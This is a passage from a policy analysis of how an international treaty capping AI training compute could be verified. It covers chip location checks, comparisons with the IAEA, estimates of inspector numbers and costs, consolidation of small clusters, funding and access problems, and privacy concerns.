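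An inspector can be fooled even with the chip in hand. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works and, ideally, having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key.

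Unreliable checks also increase the workload. If an inspector recognises only half of the chips involved in a violation, detecting the violation takes twice as many checks.

False alarms could be a bigger nuisance. In a study of 1,056 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. If owners never reported these replacements, a round of 46,000 checks after a year would find about 200 chips missing because of faults. A violation involving 1,000 chips would add only two or three. MIRI's draft would have countries update their registers at least every 90 days, which would cut the innocent cases to about 50 at most. Inspectors would still have to investigate each one to determine whether the chip had been replaced or diverted.

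### Which checks exist today?

Methods for confirming a chip's location are much more mature than methods for confirming what it has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, ranging from already usable to speculative. The table combines some of these ratings with Avellar and Grunewald's list of methods that could be ready within about a year.

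| What inspectors want to know | Usable now | Possible fairly soon | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip where the owner says it is? | Visits and serial-number checks | Recalling random chips; remote location checks | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| How much computing has it done? | Cloud billing records; power meters for rough estimates | – | Tamper-resistant meters on the chip |
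| What was the computing for? | Software that recognises training, if the owner cooperates | Versions that resist deliberate disguise | Proof that a training transcript is genuine |

Inspectors wouldn't need to visit a site if the owner sent chips to them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office, a deadline that would be hard to meet if the chip were in another country. Inspectors could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. The method is designed for export controls. A treaty body using it would need its own receiving offices and staff who could spot a swapped serial number.

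To check a chip's location remotely, a trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs its reply with its own key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is at most about 150 km away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari cites a lower figure from the same study they draw on, less than $1 million over several years.

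Because these messages take few resources to send, a monitoring body could regularly contact every running chip on its register instead of a sample. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, concludes that this approach scales better than physical inspection and is more robust than video inspections or mailing chips in. It recommends reserving physical inspections for following up on suspicious results. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings, which it says have received too little attention.

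Some of those shortcomings matter a great deal for a cap. A chip can't respond while it is switched off, in storage or in transit. An owner with very fast private connections could make a chip seem closer to a different server, and anyone who took over a trusted server could fake the measurements. Delay measurements are too coarse to tell a declared data center from a hidden one across town. Even a perfect location check would not show whether the chip had been training a forbidden model.

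On November 30, 2026, Nvidia started requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its location software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under Export Controls*. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, few compared with the 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

US law may soon require location checks more widely. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026 and may become part of the annual defense bill. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry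 Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill might not produce the random checks that sampling needs. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text lists "periodic" audits as one of several acceptable methods and does not require them to be unannounced.

### Checking what a chip was used for

Current chips collect some of the data that inspectors would want. Nvidia's H100 has counters for the operations it performs, the data it moves and the power it draws. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat because firmware can access them. The H100 can also produce a signed report on the code it runs, but Ansari says this doesn't yet work for jobs that use several GPUs, as all large training runs do.

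Software can often recognise training from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Ansari cites tests with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the existing research did not involve owners who were trying to deceive the software. An owner could slow a training run until it looked like inference. That might double the time or the number of chips needed, but a government might well accept that.

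Shavit's transcripts face a similar problem, because researchers have found ways to forge the earlier kind of training record on which they build. Nobody has yet designed a version that is both efficient and provably secure. Shavit would also exempt some chips from keeping records until inspectors can reliably tell training from the other work AI chips do, such as climate modelling. The sample could then give no assurance about how owners used the exempt chips.

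Inspectors could also attach their own equipment to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Inspectors would use these measurements to estimate the total computing done and compare it with the work the owner had declared. A large secret run would show up as a gap between the two. The researchers expect that, without substantial further research, a capable state could get around both kinds of device and the security features in the chips themselves. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start much sooner, though their effectiveness is unclear.

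Opinions differ on how serious these gaps are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. Ansari is more doubtful about treaties because the tools that would help most, such as meters on chips and proof of training, are among the least developed.

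Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. That is five and a half to eight years in all. If a cap began sooner, inspectors would have to rely on visits, owners' records and external equipment for most registered chips.

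## How large would the monitoring body have to be?

The closest existing model for a monitoring body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024.

The table shows how far 3,000 inspections a year would go if they covered AI clusters instead. It applies the most plausible range of cluster sizes (exponents of 0.5 to 0.8) to the 53 million H100e expected by the end of 2026.

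| Cluster threshold | Clusters at the end of 2026 | Inspections per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 80–100 | 30–40 a year |
| 10,000 H100e | 400–530 | 6–7 a year |
| 1,000 H100e | 1,300–3,400 | 1–2 a year |
| 16 H100e | 11,000–90,000 | one every 4–30 years |

(An illustration that assumes owners have installed every chip sold by then.)

An agency with the IAEA's workload could therefore watch the large clusters closely, but it could not cover MIRI's threshold of 16 H100e.

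### What nuclear inspectors do now

The IAEA has about 350 inspectors (heise online, *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*) out of a total staff of about 2,500 (CNN, *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*). The inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023 (Nuclear Engineering International), or about 40 days per inspector and a little under five days per inspection.

The IAEA relies on equipment for much of its monitoring between visits. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

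*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of the IAEA's €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. That is about €490,000 per inspector, including the cost of laboratories, equipment and office staff.

The IAEA's workload was almost the same in 2024 as in 2018, when it made 3,011 inspections and covered 1,314 locations, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Nuclear plants take many years to build, so inspectors can plan far ahead, but the number of AI clusters above a threshold could multiply within a few years.

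The Chemical Weapons Convention is a comparison on a smaller scale. Its members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, as Scher and colleagues note. That is about the same as the estimated number of clusters above 100,000 H100e. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of those facilities, so that part of their work is nearly finished. Under MIRI's plan, data centers would stay open and would need continued monitoring.

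### Baker's comparison with today's numbers

Baker compared AI inspections with the IAEA's on three measures and concluded that the direct costs of AI inspections would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, meaning less than ten times as large. Baker called the calculations extremely rough, and they predate most of today's large AI sites.

One measure of the body's size is the number of inspections it would make. Baker compared the IAEA's 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 with an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centers, only some of which had advanced AI chips. The comparison still holds for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), of which there are probably about 500. At a threshold of 16 H100e, visiting each cluster once a year would take 4 to 30 times as many inspections as the IAEA makes.

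Baker's second measure is the number of items that inspectors examine. The IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year, and Baker estimated that its inspectors also examined 140,000 items during inventories of nuclear material, for a total of 165,000. With 53 million H100e in the world, looking for a violation involving 1,000 H100e would take about 120,000 random checks per round. But enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP without usage records would take about 3.7 million checks a year, 22 times the IAEA's total.

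Baker divided these totals by the size of the world economy, reasoning that a world with many more chips would also be much richer. That reasoning starts from a stock of 2.5 billion chips, which would already take up a large share of the world's spending. But today's stock is far smaller and has grown about 2.7-fold in a year, much faster than any economy.

The third measure is lost production. Baker assumed that nuclear plants lose two days a year to inspections, which reduces world output by about 0.002%. For AI, Baker assumed that checking one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. At 3.7 million checks a year, that would idle 1.9% of the world's AI computing capacity. If AI accounts for about 1% of the world economy, roughly its share of spending, the loss would be 0.02% of world output, close to ten times the nuclear figure.

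Baker's conclusion therefore still looks right for a treaty that covers only large clusters and large violations. MIRI's limits are much stricter, and on two of the three measures they could raise the cost to well over ten times the IAEA's.

### The body MIRI proposes

Scher and colleagues would give the day-to-day work to a Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general with a four-year term. Its seven divisions would include one for tracking chips and chip factories, one for checking how owners use chips, and one for restricted research. An Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China, would appoint the director-general and set the budget. The two countries would have to agree on every council decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

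National governments would do much of the work. They would find the clusters on their own territory, while the technical body would coordinate international checks and collect the registers. In the version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the international agency oversees the national effort at smaller data centers to build confidence. The United States and China would also each run a separate verification program, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

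The technical body would monitor declared sites continuously. It could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors, and reruns of declared work. If it still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

Scher and colleagues point out that governments already station inspectors in private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear plant, and American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

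The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country. The country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and during that time officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. If ten countries reached the limit, there would be 200 inspections a year. The IAEA made 183 similar short-notice visits in 2018, so the number is manageable.

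The voting rule is a bigger problem than the limit of 20. The Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States, the two countries that most need to reassure each other, could each block inspections on their own territory. The inspected country must also approve the members of the team. If one of the two refused an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services, and could treat the refusal as a reason for sanctions or stronger action.

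### The first two years

The body would need far more people at the start than later. Scher and colleagues set out a schedule that begins with the largest clusters, and the table applies the cluster estimates for the end of 2026 to it.

| Deadline | Clusters that must be under monitoring | Newly added clusters | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e | 400–530 | 400–530 |
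| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e | 950–2,900 | 110–320 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e | 3,000–18,000 | 30–200 |
| Year 2 | Above 16 H100e | 6,600–72,000 | 10–110 |

On the first day, national and international staff would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft monitored the sites. Over the next nine days, investigators would use sales records, interviews and power data to find the clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100e. By day 100 they would be moving smaller clusters into secure facilities, with international inspectors accompanying all major transfers.

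The first full inventory would be a large job in itself. An inventory of a big nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, according to an IAEA publication that Baker cites. The same effort at every cluster above 10,000 H100e would take 28,000 to 74,000 inspector-days, or two to five years of the IAEA's entire field work. A chip inventory might go faster because running chips can report their serial numbers electronically, but inspectors would still have to look for chips that were switched off or missing from the owner's list.

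The schedule is realistic only if much of the work happens before the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues expect governments by then to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e and to have trained staff and prepared buildings for relocated chips. Companies that knew the treaty was coming could install cameras and devices that limit network speed, so inspectors would only have to check the equipment.

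The final deadline of two years conflicts with the draft's main text, which allows only 120 days for all covered clusters. Meeting the 120-day limit would leave 20 days after the day-100 deadline, so authorities would have to register between 330 and 3,600 clusters a day. Two years is much more plausible, though thousands of small clusters would go unmonitored until then.

### A staffing example

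Nobody has published a staffing plan for this kind of monitoring body, so the example below assumes the number of inspectors. It assigns more of them to larger clusters because someone could use those to break the ban faster.

| Cluster size | Inspectors per cluster | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100,000 H100e | 10 | Keep two people on duty at all hours |
| 10,000–100,000 H100e | 2 | Work on site during the day, as at US nuclear plants |
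| 1,000–10,000 H100e | 0.5 | Make four visits a year of the IAEA's average length |
| 16–1,000 H100e | 0.05 | Make one visit a year, with two people for one day |

Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so two posts need ten inspectors. The last two rows assume each inspector spends 40 days a year in the field, as at the IAEA. The next table shows the total number of inspectors for each threshold and what they would cost at the IAEA's €490,000 per inspector.

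| Cluster threshold | Share of the world's chips covered | Inspectors | Compared with the IAEA's 350 | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 46–74% | 800–1,000 | 2–3 times | €0.4–0.5 billion |
| 10,000 H100e | 70–92% | 1,600–1,700 | 5 times | €0.8 billion |
| 1,000 H100e | 85–98% | 2,100–3,100 | 6–9 times | €1–1.5 billion |
| 16 H100e | 100% | 2,600–7,600 | 7–22 times | €1.3–3.7 billion |

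(Shares are by capacity in H100e. The inspectors include national staff as well as international ones.)

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 16 H100e multiplies the number of clusters by roughly 30 to 170, but the number of inspectors grows less than fivefold because the smallest clusters get only one announced visit a year. That would not stop a determined cheat. If inspectors visited these clusters four times a year, the number of inspectors would rise to between 4,000 and 21,000. On the other hand, local inspectors who didn't have to travel abroad could probably spend far more than 40 days a year in the field.

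The example leaves out several other jobs. If 50 factories that make memory, processors and servers each needed ten inspectors, that would add 500 people. Checking compliance with the research ban would also take staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical employees. If two interviewers spent a day with each of them every year, the interviews would take 10,000 working days, more than two-thirds of the IAEA's yearly time in the field. The separate American and Chinese programs would also duplicate some of the work.

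Even the highest cost in the table, €3.7 billion, is less than 0.5% of what companies are spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026. Hiring staff might be harder than funding the body, since many suitable engineers work for the companies it would inspect.

These numbers are for the end of 2026. If chip production and algorithmic progress both continued for five more years, the cap would cover a projected 720,000 to 14 million clusters. Even with one inspector for every 20 clusters, monitoring them would take 36,000 to 700,000 inspectors.

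### Fewer places to watch

Moving small clusters into shared buildings would shrink the permanent workload. In the estimates above, clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100e hold 1.2 to 7.7 million H100e in total. Those chips could all fit in 12 to 77 buildings of 100,000 H100e each. The total number of places to watch would fall from 11,000–90,000 to 1,400–3,500.

With ten inspectors in each shared building, the whole system would need about 2,200 to 3,900 inspectors, compared with 2,600 to 7,600 without consolidation. Supervision would also be much better, because inspectors would watch the chips all the time instead of visiting once a year.

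The draft gives the technical body some control over how many sites it would have to monitor. Countries could not spread their chips over so many locations that monitoring became infeasible, and the body could order them to consolidate further. Every site might also have to be within 12 hours' travel for inspectors from an airport with scheduled international flights. Baker likewise suggests governments could limit the number of data centers they authorise.

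The main obstacle is finding somewhere to put the chips. At the efficiency of today's largest sites, 1.2 to 7.7 million H100e would need roughly 1 to 10 gigawatts, and older chips would need more. The low end is about the power of Colossus 2, and the high end is more than half the combined power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Scher and colleagues accept that governments might have to build new capacity first, so 100 days looks optimistic.

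Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging owners to move their chips with incentives such as subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy the chips. The US Constitution would require the government to compensate owners if it took their chips.

Another advantage of consolidation, according to Scher and colleagues, is that other countries could more easily disable the chips if a government broke the agreement. A government that distrusted the United States or China might see this as a reason not to join.

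### Money and access

The IAEA's funding crisis suggests that a monitoring body would need reliable funding as well as a large staff. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45% of its annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late. For 2025 alone, members had left €124.2 million unpaid, nearly a third of the total due, according to an EU statement.

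MIRI's body would depend on the same two countries for even more of its money. The draft has Executive Council members pay the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would pay all of it. At the IAEA, the largest contributor's basic share is 25%, according to its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). A late payment by either the United States or China could leave MIRI's inspectors unpaid worldwide, including in the country that hadn't paid. A fee on chip sales would spread the cost, but the draft doesn't include one.

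Inspectors also need governments to let them in. Iran has kept the IAEA out of all its nuclear sites except the Bushehr power plant, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). The agency therefore could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about the nuclear material Iran had previously declared, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. More inspectors would not have helped without access, since the IAEA already knew what material it was looking for and roughly where that material had been.

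Undeclared sites are even harder to monitor. By 2024, 137 countries had given the IAEA its broadest standard inspection rights, but the agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was still assessing whether another 61 had undeclared material or activities.

Baker finds a similar pattern in the history of nuclear inspections. The IAEA originally focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments responded by giving the agency much stronger powers. Baker finds no known major failures under the strengthened system, though few countries are known to have tested it. An AI monitoring body could also start with weak powers and gain stronger ones, but it might not have decades to learn.

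### From a few companies to private homes

As the threshold falls, the monitoring body has to deal with more owners and different kinds of owners. Above 100,000 H100e, it would mostly deal with a few very large technology companies that already employ lawyers and compliance staff. Many of their sites are publicly known. Inspectors might learn trade secrets there but would have little reason to look into anyone's private life.

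A threshold of 10,000 H100e would cover smaller cloud companies and some government computing centers. A threshold of 1,000 would also cover large research machines and businesses that run their own AI systems. Some military and intelligence data centers could be covered at any of these levels. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at such sites, but they acknowledge that members might consider this unfair. Limiting inspectors' access would also give a government an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

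At 16 H100e, the rules would apply to university departments, startups and ordinary companies with two or three AI servers. A hospital that bought one new server to analyse medical images could then own a covered cluster. These owners have no staff to deal with inspectors, and under MIRI's plan most would have to give up physical possession of their chips.

If better training methods lowered the threshold to the level of gaming computers, the body would have to monitor households. Governments would have to rely on software on people's computers, purchase records, or data from internet and electricity providers. None of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for monitoring chip use involves private homes.

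Other parts of the draft would affect individuals even at a high threshold. To get approval for a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the training data, which could include medical or banking records. The draft requires access logs and bars inspectors from taking data away. Governments might also track where former AI researchers worked, and American and Chinese officials could interview them, possibly with someone from their own government present.

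### Would the body be a danger in itself?

Critics worry that governments could use a system for monitoring chips to control people. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse several parts of their plan, including central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. It could use the research ban as an excuse to question scientists it disliked, or deny computing power to its opponents.

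The plan would also give some countries more power than others. The United States and China would receive all of the technical body's information about every member's chips. The draft allows for hardware that would let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Other countries could join the council's discussions by invitation, but they could vote only if they became council members.

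Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. Without an agreement, they think a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its developers managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would have economic, military or technological power that nobody else could match. An agreement would give societies time to decide how to govern such a system before anyone built it.

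They also argue that governments could limit abuse by sharing control among several countries, defining the body's powers narrowly and making its work transparent. They note that the United States already carries out extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts publication of nuclear research.

How persuasive this comparison is depends partly on when the reader expects superintelligence. A reader who thinks it is close will see even an intrusive inspectorate as less dangerous than permanent rule by a handful of people. A reader who thinks it is decades away, or impossible, would compare the plan with ordinary life today and see mostly new powers for governments. Existing surveillance shows that such powers are workable, which supports the plan, but also that governments tend to keep them, which supports the objection.

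The proposed safeguards are less developed than the monitoring powers. The draft's detailed whistleblower protections are mainly for people who report forbidden AI work. People reporting an inspector for spying on a company, or a government for misusing the list of researchers, would need a similar reporting channel and an independent court or ombudsman to hear the complaint.

The threshold affects this dispute as much as the budget. A body that watched a few hundred large data centers would resemble existing industrial regulators, and narrow legal limits could probably contain it. Those limits would be much harder to maintain if the body had to search for chips in small offices and homes. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to avoid that outcome. They would accept closer monitoring of a few thousand researchers to avoid monitoring everyone who owns a powerful computer.
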